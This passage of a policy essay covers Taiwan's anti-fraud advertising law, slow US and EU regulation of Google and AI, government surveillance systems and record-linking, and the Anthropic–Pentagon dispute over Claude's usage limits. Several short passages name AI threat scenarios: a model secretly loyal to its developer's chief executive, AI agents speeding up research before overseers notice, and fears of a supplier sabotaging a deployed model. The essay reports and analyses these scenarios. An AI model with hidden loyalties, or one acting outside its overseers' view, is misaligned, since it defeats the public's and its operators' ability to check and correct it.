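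Victims' losses took longer to fall. Police recorded NT$13.1 billion in August 2024, the law's first full month, according to TVBS. Losses still averaged NT$12.4 billion a month in the last quarter of that year, based on the total reported by the Taipei Times. By November 2025, monthly losses had fallen to NT$6 billion, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange.

If scammers had switched methods, other kinds of fraud should have grown as fake-investment scams declined. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site, published cabinet figures comparing fraud in August 2026 with fraud in August 2024.

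| Type of fraud | Change in cases | Change in losses |
|---|---|---|
| Fake investments | −83% | −89% |
| Fake buyers who cheat sellers | −84% | −84% |
| Fake romance leading to investment | −40% | −46% |
| Fake police and prosecutors | −18% | −35% |
| Shopping scams in posts and on single-page websites | +56% | +733% |
| All types | −43% | −71% |

Only shopping scams grew. Many of them offer fruit or household goods in the name of a real farmer or small business, so each victim loses little. Losses from shopping scams grew more than eightfold but still made up only about 9% of all losses. As a share of total losses in August 2024, they rose from about 0.3% to 2.6%, while all other losses fell from 99.7% to 26.4%. The increase therefore offset only about 3% of the fall in other losses, although it brought fraud to many more people.

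Scammers do not seem to have gone back to the telephone either. Gogolook, which makes a caller identification app, counted 37% fewer scam calls and texts in 2025 than in 2024 (Focus Taiwan, 2026). The company sells protection against fraud, so it has no commercial reason to understate the problem. In December 2026 it still described scam advertisements as rampant on social media. About 48% of them concerned shopping and only 9% finance and investment. The improvement may not last, since police in the city of Taichung said in November 2026 that fake-investment cases had recently risen, although total losses there had fallen by 44% in a year.

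The advertising rules were not the only cause of the improvement. Over the same period, banks questioned customers who made suspicious transfers and cooperated to freeze accounts faster. Police figures also leave out victims who don't report the fraud. A survey of 5,003 people in Taiwan, reported by the Taipei Times in October 2024, put losses over 12 months at NT$239.5 billion. That is about 50% more than a year of losses at the August 2024 rate.

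When Meta blocks an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, it shows the same advertisements more often in other countries, so some of the harm moves abroad. According to an internal document from March 2025 quoted by Reuters, the revenue was "rerouted to the remaining target countries" and this "would go for harm as well". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Meta estimated verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of its revenue. Taiwan's law cost Meta little partly because few other countries had one like it. If many countries passed such laws, Meta would have fewer places to send the blocked advertisements and a stronger reason to fight the laws.

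### Consultations the government can ignore

The ministry described the assembly's opinions as "important references" for policy, so it could have set them aside. The government could also set aside the results of vTaiwan, an online consultation process that volunteers began after demonstrators occupied parliament in 2014. Its best-known case is the 2015 discussion of Uber. In an interview on archive.tw, Tang says participants agreed within three weeks that Uber should not undercut taxi meters but could charge more at busy times. Settling the dispute took far longer. Uber suspended its service in February 2017 after heavy fines, returned two months later, and in 2019 was protesting against new rules for the rental cars its drivers used.

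By 2018 vTaiwan had dealt with 26 questions, and its organisers said that about 80% had led to government action. Others stalled. Participants agreed in 2016 on how shops might safely sell alcohol online, but online sales remained banned for years. The government has used vTaiwan much less since 2018. Petitions have slightly more force, because ministries must respond once 5,000 people sign one. Secondary school pupils used a petition to win a later start to the school day.

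Tang connects these consultations with a rise in the president's approval rating from 9% in 2014 to over 70% in 2020. But the two figures are for different presidents, and the rating of the second, Tsai Ing-wen, had fallen to about 25% in late 2018, four years after vTaiwan began. Her government's early success against Covid is a more likely cause of the 2020 peak.

That success did not last. Taiwan had seven Covid deaths in 2020 and about 850 by the end of 2021, but more than 14,000 people died in 2022, when the Omicron variant spread. Many of the oldest people were still unvaccinated. In April 2022 the government rationed rapid tests through pharmacies, as it had masks, and volunteers again mapped the stock. People could see where the tests were, but there were too few tests, and people queued for hours. Persuading reluctant old people to accept a vaccine takes months and has to happen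 before a wave of infections arrives, so a hotline where callers get a reply within a day is of limited use.

### Copying the methods abroad

Taiwan has advantages that other countries may lack. It has a single national government, one health insurer and about 23 million people. Fear of interference from China also gives rival parties a shared reason to want to know who pays for political advertisements. Population matters less for citizens' assemblies, because a result of 85% among 436 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about three percentage points whether the country has 23 million inhabitants or 330 million. Taiwan's reforms cannot have required high trust in the government at the start, because it was very unpopular in 2014.

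The mask map was easy to copy. South Korean programmers cited Taiwan when they persuaded their government to publish real-time figures on mask stocks, and Finjon Kiang, a programmer in Tainan who speaks no Korean, wrote the first map for them. Political methods have spread more slowly. In the United States, Google's Jigsaw unit and the Napolitan Institute brought together five people from each congressional district to discuss freedom and equality, but Tang names no law that resulted. California consults residents about AI and work through a platform called Engaged California, and a state bill would make such consultations permanent. In Japan, Takahiro Anno, an engineer who gathered policy ideas online in a similar way, won a seat in the upper house in 2025.

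### Who held the data and computing power afterwards

None of the three fixes took data or computing power away from its owners. The mask map let citizens see figures that the state continued to collect. Facebook showed the public who was paying for political advertisements but kept the records and the search tool. Both changes imposed some restraint by making the state and Facebook easier to check.

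The fraud law may have added to the data the platforms hold. They now collect proof of identity from advertisers, and the government can demand it. The Ministry of Digital Affairs also sends them the fraud patterns it discovers, which they use to train their own detection models. Members of the 2024 assembly considered one proposal to open up the platforms' systems, by requiring them to disclose the algorithms that analyse content and data. Support for it dropped from 83% to 56% during the day, by far the largest fall on any question.

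A Utah law that Tang worked on with the state's governor goes further than anything in these three cases. It lets people who leave a social network take their contacts and past posts to a competitor. That would weaken a platform's exclusive control over its users' records, although the old network could keep its own copy.

Separately from these repairs, Taiwan has tried to widen access to computing power. Since 2024 the ministry has lent chips to software companies, and 186 had used the service by the end of 2025. The ministry had 40 chips, with plans for 140, while Google has the equivalent of about 5 million.

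## How long laws and competition cases take in larger democracies

Taiwan can fine Google and Meta, but it has little say over how they gather data and build models elsewhere. The United States, where both companies are based, and the European Union, with about 450 million people, have more influence. The US and EU have spent years trying to limit what the largest technology companies and AI developers can do.

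### The US case against Google's search monopoly

Google pays browser makers, phone manufacturers and mobile networks to make its search engine the default, and few people change it. According to the appeal brief the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) filed in October, these payments reached $26.3 billion in 2021, and the contracts covered about half of all American searches. The clicks from those searches help Google improve its results, and the advertising pays for the next round of contracts. The trial court found that Google had trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, and that Microsoft would need over 17 years to collect as much. The court's findings support Harari's claim that data gives its owner an advantage, at least in search.

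The Justice Department and a group of states sued in October 2020. They waited 64 months for the first remedy:

- 20 months to gather evidence, until June 2022;
- 26 months until Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law, after a ten-week trial with 48 witnesses in court;
- 13 months until he decided on remedies;
- 5 months until the remedies took effect in February 2026.

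Google can no longer demand exclusivity. It must also share parts of its search index and user data with "qualified competitors", though not its advertising data, as Fortune (2025) reported. For five years these competitors can also show Google's results to their own users, but for at most 40% of queries in the first year and a falling share after that, so they have to build their own engines. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default status. He said he might reconsider the payments if competition did not recover.

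Ending exclusivity only required Google to change its contracts, but sharing data safely takes more preparation. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported in May that Google did not yet have to hand over any data. A committee of five experts still had to propose licence terms and privacy safeguards, and nobody had decided which companies would qualify.

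Google asked Mehta to suspend data sharing during its appeal, arguing that disclosure could harm users' privacy. He refused on 7 May because sharing was still months away, so nobody could yet judge the harm. The slow preparation has therefore prevented a suspension for now. However, according to MLex (2026), the Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, and Google can then ask again.

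Both sides have appealed. Google says it won customers "fair and square", while the government wants the ban on payments that Mehta rejected. They jointly asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court usually rules about a year after the notice of appeal, which Google filed in January, and the loser can then appeal to the Supreme Court.

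The market changed during the case. ChatGPT appeared two years after the lawsuit began, and Mehta extended the data-sharing order to AI companies that plan to compete in search. He also thought Google's payments had become less harmful, because AI companies had more money to compete than older search engines did. The Justice Department, by contrast, argues that Google could use its monopoly profits to keep AI products out too, and that the chance to prevent this may pass before the courts act.

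### The EU's Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules in advance for very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, so regulators don't have to prove in each case that a gatekeeper has harmed competition. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in December 2020, and Google's duties under it began in March 2024. These include sharing anonymised data about queries and clicks with other search engines on fair terms.

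Google and its competitors disagreed about what that meant. Google wanted to remove over 90% of unique queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). Small search engines most need help with rare queries, because their own users seldom type them. But these queries can also identify people. In 2006 the internet company AOL published searches from about 650,000 users without their names, and reporters still traced one woman from her searches.

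On 16 July 2026 the Commission settled the terms. The decision came six months after formal proceedings began, according to The News International's *Google ordered to open search data to AI rivals under EU rules* (2026). Competitors, including AI chatbots, will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost. Google must also open 11 features of its Android phone software to other companies' AI services. Licensing starts in January 2027.

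A remedy about a year after proceedings began is far quicker than anything in the US case, but passing the law and applying it to Google took over three years. The search company DuckDuckGo also complains that, under the remedy's terms, competitors must pass external audits while nobody outside Google audits the costs and filters it reports (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*).

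The DMA has not yet done as much about computing power. Its list of services includes cloud computing but has no category for AI models. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should count as gatekeepers, aiming to finish within about a year. Once designated, companies have six months to comply, so on that timetable any new duties would start in about May 2027.

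### The EU AI Act and its postponement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties start in stages. According to the Commission's *AI Act* page, eight bans took effect in February 2025, including one on "social scoring" (rating people by their behaviour). Rules for general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later.

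The strictest duties for those who use AI to judge people apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or helps decide who gets public benefits. The makers of these systems must manage risks, check their data and allow for human oversight. These rules were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards on how to comply were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted it and took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2028.

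The EU passed this postponement in eight months, while the original Act took more than three years. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She thinks the rules demand too much and that the delay leaves most of those demands in place. The delay also means that people whose benefits have been stopped by a faulty system must go another 16 months without these protections.

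The same amendment shows that the EU can respond faster to a vivid harm. From December 2026, it bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Apps for this had existed since 2019, but pressure for a ban grew after users of xAI's chatbot Grok made such images in large numbers around the start of 2026. The ban takes effect about 11 months after that. It had few open opponents and did not threaten the main business of any large company.

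### US laws on frontier developers

Congress has left much of the regulation of frontier developers to the states. In February 2024 a California senator introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

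SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report such dangers. Fines reach $1 million per violation, which is little for a company that spends billions on chips.

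New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

These laws make developers easier to watch without changing who owns the chips. Their definitions of catastrophe mainly cover mass deaths and very costly damage, so they might not apply to a model secretly loyal to its developer's chief executive until somebody used it.

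The federal government has tried to override state laws of this kind. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override many of these laws.

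### Response times compared with the growth of AI

The table shows the number of months from public notice of each problem and from the first bill or lawsuit. The date of public notice is a matter of judgement. The table uses the Commission's July 2018 fine over Google's Android contracts, an April 2019 expert report to the Commission on access to platforms' data, the Commission's February 2020 white paper on AI, and the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

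| Remedy | In force | Months from notice | Months from bill or lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of Google's exclusive search contracts (US) | February 2026 | 91 | 64 |
| Google's search data for competitors (US) | Not by May 2026 | Over 94 | Over 67 |
| Google's general duty to share search data (EU) | March 2024 | 59 | 39 |
| Detailed terms for sharing that data (EU) | January 2027 | 93 | 73 |
| First AI Act bans | February 2025 | 60 | 46 |
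| AI Act rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027 | 94 | 80 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 34 | 23 |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 46 | 22 |

Other starting points would give longer times. The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, began investigating Google's search business in 2011 and closed the case in January 2013 without suing. Counting from then would add seven years to the top two rows. Even California, the fastest, took 34 months, compared with 20 for Taiwan's fraud law.

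AI developers have moved much faster. In August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force and Mehta ruled against Google, the world's largest AI data centre had about 81,000 H100-equivalents. By November 2026, the largest had about 14 times as many, according to Epoch AI's figures. Models' capabilities have also grown quickly. Mozilla estimated that the length of task they can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, it would grow about 7.5-fold during the AI Act's 16-month postponement (2^(16/5.5)) and 18-fold during the 23 months between California's first bill and SB 53.

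This growth can also change whom a law covers. Suppose a data centre uses all its chips to train one model, and each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The largest site of August 2024 would have needed 36 days to reach SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the largest site of November 2026 would need two and a half days. The threshold will therefore cover more models over time, while better methods may let a dangerous model stay below it. California's lawmakers expected this and told a state agency to recommend new definitions every year.

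General laws stay usable for longer as technology changes. The Justice Department sued Google under the Sherman Act of 1890, which does not mention any technology. But because the Act is so general, the government had to prove that search was a separate market, that Google dominated it, and that Google's contracts kept competitors out.

### Why it takes so long, and which delays protect people

Most of the time before Mehta's ruling went to proving the case. Some of that time protects everyone, because a government that could break up a company on accusation alone could use the same power on a newspaper or on an AI developer that refused an illegal order. Delays caused by destroying evidence have no such benefit, and the trial court found that Google had destroyed employees' messages for years, even after it had a duty to keep them.

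Appeals also correct mistakes. In 2022 the EU's General Court upheld most of the Commission's 2018 decision against Google, but rejected the part about payments to phone makers and networks for installing only Google's search app, because the Commission had not properly proved the harm. The American court later reached a different conclusion about similar payments after hearing much more evidence. A suspension during an appeal is harder to justify when the defendant is already dominant, because the company keeps gaining data and money in the meantime.

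Divided powers delay good and bad measures alike. Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve an EU law, and in spring 2026 they disagreed for weeks about which products the postponement should cover. In the United States, a Senate vote stopped the House from cancelling every state's AI rules at once. States can act while Congress hesitates, and companies can still challenge state laws in court. The states are a second repair mechanism, in the sense used earlier, and a federal override would remove it without necessarily replacing it.

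Lobbying is harder to judge. Companies know things that legislators don't, and the expert report written between SB 1047 and SB 53 probably improved the law. But influence depends heavily on money. When Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress, a political fund with over $100 million announced it would oppose him. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

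Governments can shorten many of these delays without weakening anyone's right to a hearing. They can hire technical staff before a case begins, write standards before the rules that depend on them, and set deadlines for decisions, as the DMA does. *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026), by KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, argues that enforcing the Google order will require technical expertise and close monitoring. Nearly half a year after the judgment, the committee meant to provide both had still not settled basic terms.

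Faster proceedings would not guarantee a strong remedy. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that US competition authorities have tried three times to break up large technology companies and failed each time. Cases against Amazon and Apple have yet to go to trial.

### Whether this pace may be enough

A slow law does less harm if the technology it regulates also spreads slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect models to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will limit how fast AI changes society. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little from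 replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around them, which took decades.

On this view, courts and legislatures have more time than a chart of computing power suggests. Kapoor and colleagues describe institutions as a source of stability but say they need serious reform, and they call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences against AI risks. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they would not rely on keeping AI out of the wrong hands or on training it to behave well. A hospital that can work without its computers, for example, is safer from attack whichever model the attacker uses.

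This argument is strong for AI that has to fit into hospitals, schools and ordinary firms, but weaker for organisations that already control how AI reaches people. Google can add an AI product to a search engine that billions of people already use, so they don't have to change their habits. A police force that already has cameras and identity records may need only new software, such as the DeepSeek models that Chinese police have adopted.

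People who expect AI to speed up AI research also object that a developer using its models to design better ones needs no customers or clinical trials, and that its own staff are probably the quickest to adopt them. *AI 2027*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a company whose AI agents make research dozens of times faster within a year. In the scenario, most of the change happens inside the company before the public or the government understands it.

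Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with answers that are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. However, much AI research has checkable results. For example, a developer can measure whether a new method trains a model with less computing power. Automating only the checkable research could speed up progress considerably, until experiments ran short of chips. The disagreement is partly about how much AI research is checkable, and repeated tests of AI agents on whole research projects could help settle it.

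If lawmakers want the tasks that models can complete to grow no more than fourfold between the first bill and the law's start, they have time for two doublings, or 11 months at Mozilla's rate. None of the laws in the table took effect that quickly. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, lawmakers would have two months.

Legislatures can act within two months in an emergency. In 2008 the US Congress approved a $700 billion rescue of the banks 13 days after the Treasury sent it a proposal. But the law gave the Treasury wide discretion over the money, and a hurried law on AI could give the executive more power than legislators would normally allow. Congress also acted because the bank failures were public, whereas rapid progress inside an AI company might be visible only to its staff. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of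 the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models. Those summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so officials may know about a danger well before voters do.

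## Whether democracies restrain their own surveillance systems

Laws like SB 53 let governments watch AI companies but hardly limit governments' own use of AI. Tang expects open societies to correct their mistakes, but this becomes harder if an elected government turns into the single centre that Harari warns about. Recent evidence on whether democracies restrain their own surveillance comes from a comparison of surveillance systems in six countries, the linking of US federal records, and a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

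### Six systems under different governments

Sania and colleagues asked which features of AI systems help governments to rule in authoritarian ways. They expected the answer to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies. They chose systems for which there was credible evidence of AI use and enough public information in English, and which were used for surveillance, predictive policing or controlling information. They also wanted a range of political regimes, which they judged using democracy ratings from V-Dem and Freedom House.

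| System | Country | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Cameras that read number plates |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | 13 police forces look for suspects in public places |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Amsterdam's software for spotting welfare fraud |
| Lavender | Israel | The army identifies suspected militants in Gaza |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Police combine records on people in Xinjiang |
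| Sfera | Russia | Cameras recognise faces in the Moscow metro |

The researchers followed each system through ten stages: the original idea, its public justification, procurement, design, connection to other systems, testing, launch, oversight, safeguards and current state. At each stage they looked for features that support six authoritarian practices: monopolising force, weakening accountability, keeping safeguards that exist only on paper, controlling information, punishing people in advance and excluding minorities.

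These features appeared under both democratic and authoritarian governments. Police in Xinjiang draw on records of second-hand car sales and Sfera draws on passport data, but Flock's network also connects to national police databases, which are often out of date. A 2022 Russian law exempts the police from its limits on biometric data. Britain has no specific law on facial recognition, so officers have wide discretion under a patchwork of guidance. The Israeli army says its analysts check each of Lavender's targets against international law, but Sania and colleagues cite journalists who found that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man.

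The study could not have shown that democracies restrain such systems better, because it looked only for features that enable authoritarian rule and left those that prevent it for later research. It also covered only systems that already fitted a category of authoritarian use. Six cases are very few, especially when one is a trial of welfare software and another is a system that helps an army choose whom to kill.

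Some of the study's findings do suggest that the type of government matters. Outside evaluators tested only the Dutch and British systems. By 2022 Russian police had used Sfera to detain 141 people for protesting, and they arrested some former protesters just before public holidays, when no protest had begun. The study reports nothing similar for the British vans.

SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six that officials formally ended. Early tests showed that it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. After several bias audits, the city abandoned it, citing figures showing that it did worse than the existing method. Sania and colleagues conclude that governments should set standards before a trial starts, so that officials can drop a failed system without losing face. But SlimmeCheck was still a trial, and ending it disrupted no service that people relied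 on.

### A camera network with thousands of owners

Flock is harder to stop. Its cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads the number plates and records details such as make and colour. Police can search for a car or receive an alert when a wanted one passes. Towns, shops and residents' associations buy the cameras and own the recordings. Sania and colleagues report that the network operates in more than 6,000 cities. Many owners share their recordings with police elsewhere.

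In May 2025, a sheriff's officer in Texas searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras across the country for a woman, including cameras in states where abortion is legal. The officer typed that she had had an abortion as the reason for the search. The sheriff said that her family feared for her safety, but records later showed that his office had opened a death investigation over the fetus. Journalists found the search because Flock requires users to log a reason. Many users type only "investigation", and if the officer had done the same, nobody reading the log would have noticed anything unusual.

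Responsibility for the network is divided among Flock, its customers and the police. Private owners get no legal training, and Flock cannot detect abuse by its users. Some states forbid their police to share plate records with federal immigration agents, but a willing local officer can run the search for the agents.

This is a drawback of keeping data in many hands, as Tang recommends. Suppose that n police forces can search a shared network and each has a probability p of running an improper search for somebody else in a given year. The chance of at least one such search is

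1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,000 forces and a probability of 0.1% each, the probability for at least one force is 63%. Separate owners protect people if all of them must agree to a search, but they add to the danger if any one of them can permit it. Tang's contact-tracing example, Logboard, was the safer kind because nobody could search all the phones at once.

Courts have found it hard to say when such a network becomes too intrusive. In Norfolk, Virginia, 176 Flock cameras recorded one resident's car 526 times in four and a half months, or about four times a day. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the city needed no warrant, because the cameras did not reveal the whole of his movements. A much denser network might reveal that much, but a city can build one a few cameras at a time, with no single addition making much difference.

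Voters can act sooner. Austin, Texas, and Evanston, Illinois, ended their use of Flock cameras in 2025 after public complaints. But their residents still pass cameras belonging to neighbouring towns, where they have no vote.

### Linking the federal government's records

The US government holds records far more revealing than number plates, and for decades the law kept many of them apart. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids an agency to disclose a person's record without consent unless an exception applies, such as when an employee needs it for their job. A 1988 amendment allows agencies to compare their databases by computer if they sign a written agreement and let people contest a match before they lose benefits. Tax records have stricter rules.

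On 20 January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team meant to modernise technology and cut spending, and ordered agencies to give it access to their unclassified records. In a second order, on 20 March, he told agencies to remove barriers to sharing data and sought "unfettered access to comprehensive data" from state programmes that receive federal money.

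The administration mainly argued that separate databases hide fraud. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, has estimated that the government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion to fraud each year. Comparing records can reveal payments to people who have died or who claim the same benefit in two states. Detecting fraud is a good reason to match particular records under the 1988 rules, but a weaker reason to let a new team read whole databases or to use health records to find immigrants.

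An executive order cannot change the Privacy Act, so unions, states and campaign groups asked judges to decide whether each transfer fitted an exception.

| Records | What officials did | First order against it | Position in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury payments | Gave DOGE staff access | After about a week | Trained staff could have access |
| Social Security | Gave DOGE staff access | After about five weeks | Supreme Court had restored access |
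| Medicaid, the health programme for poor people | Sent records to immigration authorities | After about nine weeks | Authorities could use addresses and other basic details, but not medical records, from the states that sued |
| Taxpayers' addresses | Agreed to share them with immigration authorities | After seven and a half months | Order in force, but an appeals court had sided with the government in a similar case |

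The Social Security Administration holds the earnings, bank details and some medical records of nearly everybody in the United States. In March 2025 a judge in Maryland limited DOGE's access because the government had not explained why the team needed so much. On 6 June the Supreme Court lifted the limits, with three justices dissenting. The majority wrote only a short order, which allowed DOGE staff to see the records to do their work.

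The government later admitted that the Maryland court had received wrong information. In January 2026 the Justice Department disclosed that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an outside server that the agency had not approved. One staff member had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to match voter rolls and overturn election results in some states. The agency could not say exactly what had been on the server. Judges can enforce limits on access only if somebody keeps a reliable record of who copied what. In this case the court had relied on the account of the agency it was supposed to check.

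The tax case shows how a court order can come too late. The law lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) give investigators a taxpayer's address for a criminal case only if they first supply the person's name and the address they already have. In 2025 immigration authorities asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people at once. The IRS matched about 47,000 of them and sent them the results in August. On 21 November, 15 weeks later, a judge in Washington found that the IRS had probably broken the law and suspended the policy.

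The government also turned SAVE, an older system for checking immigrants' status, into a way of checking citizens. In 2025 it connected SAVE to Social Security records and let states submit voters' names in bulk. Texas checked its 18 million registered voters and flagged 2,724, or 0.015%, as possible non-citizens. In Travis County, which includes Austin, officials found that about a quarter of those flagged had already shown proof of citizenship. A wrongly flagged citizen can lose the chance to vote if the letter asking for proof goes to an old address.

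States have been one of the stronger checks, because they hold records that the federal government wants. In October 2025 a judge in California stopped the Agriculture Department from withholding money from states that refused to hand over details of people on food aid. In early 2026 judges in California, Oregon and Michigan dismissed Justice Department lawsuits demanding full voter rolls. Other states handed over their rolls voluntarily, so a resident's protection depended on who governed the state.

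By early 2026, the government had connected many databases but had not announced one combined file on everyone. The connections may serve the same purpose, because a language model with access to the tax, health and immigration systems can query each in turn and read the answers cheaply. Judges had acted within weeks in three of the four cases, far faster than in the Google cases, but they mostly limited particular transfers, and Congress left the general rules of 1974 unchanged.

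### The limits Anthropic refused to drop

Anthropic tried to limit by contract how the Pentagon could use its model, Claude. The undisputed facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but barred "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons kill without human control. The Pentagon knew of these limits when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and when, in July 2025, it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

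That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". The linked databases are an example. An agency may hold each record legally, and there may be no law against using a model to combine them into a profile of every citizen.

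On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he said, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

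The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, an under secretary, called Anthropic a hostile party. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

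### What the two courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures 17 days later. On 27 August she ruled without a trial that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. To avoid that finding, the government had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. Lin held that it had not shown this. The same restrictions had applied for two years without anybody calling them a risk, and officials had complained in statements about Anthropic's "arrogance" and its conduct in the press.

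Lin also rejected the government's technical case. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once it runs on the Pentagon's systems. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a later version, but the Pentagon tests each version before using it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

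In April, however, the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

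The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. The law before Lin covers an "adversary" who may "sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system. The 2018 law before the D.C. Circuit covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Because Anthropic trains refusals into Claude and the Pentagon needs new versions, the majority thought it irrelevant that the company has no remote switch.

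The courts also disagreed about motive, a question that doesn't depend on the wording of the laws. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. That plausibly explains why the Pentagon stopped using Claude. It is a weaker explanation for Hegseth's ban on unrelated business, since a caterer that uses Claude to write menus doesn't endanger any weapon. Lin's case included that wider ban, but the D.C. Circuit's did not.

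Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the context of nearby verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the 2018 law covers deliberate deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning applies to the proposal to train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. A developer that trains such refusals is also shaping what its product will do, and officials who insist that an order is lawful could call the refusal a denial of function. The majority did not rule on such a case, but its reading requires no bad motive, so a developer could no longer rely on good intentions as a defence.

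While both rulings were in force that autumn, other agencies could use Claude again, but the Pentagon and its contractors could not use it in the department's systems. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

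### The case against letting suppliers set limits

Americans elect the president and the Congress that controls the military's budget, but nobody elects Anthropic's managers. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The majority of a US appeals court agreed that elected officials and their appointees, in this case the president and Hegseth, should decide "how best to balance the competing risks", according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

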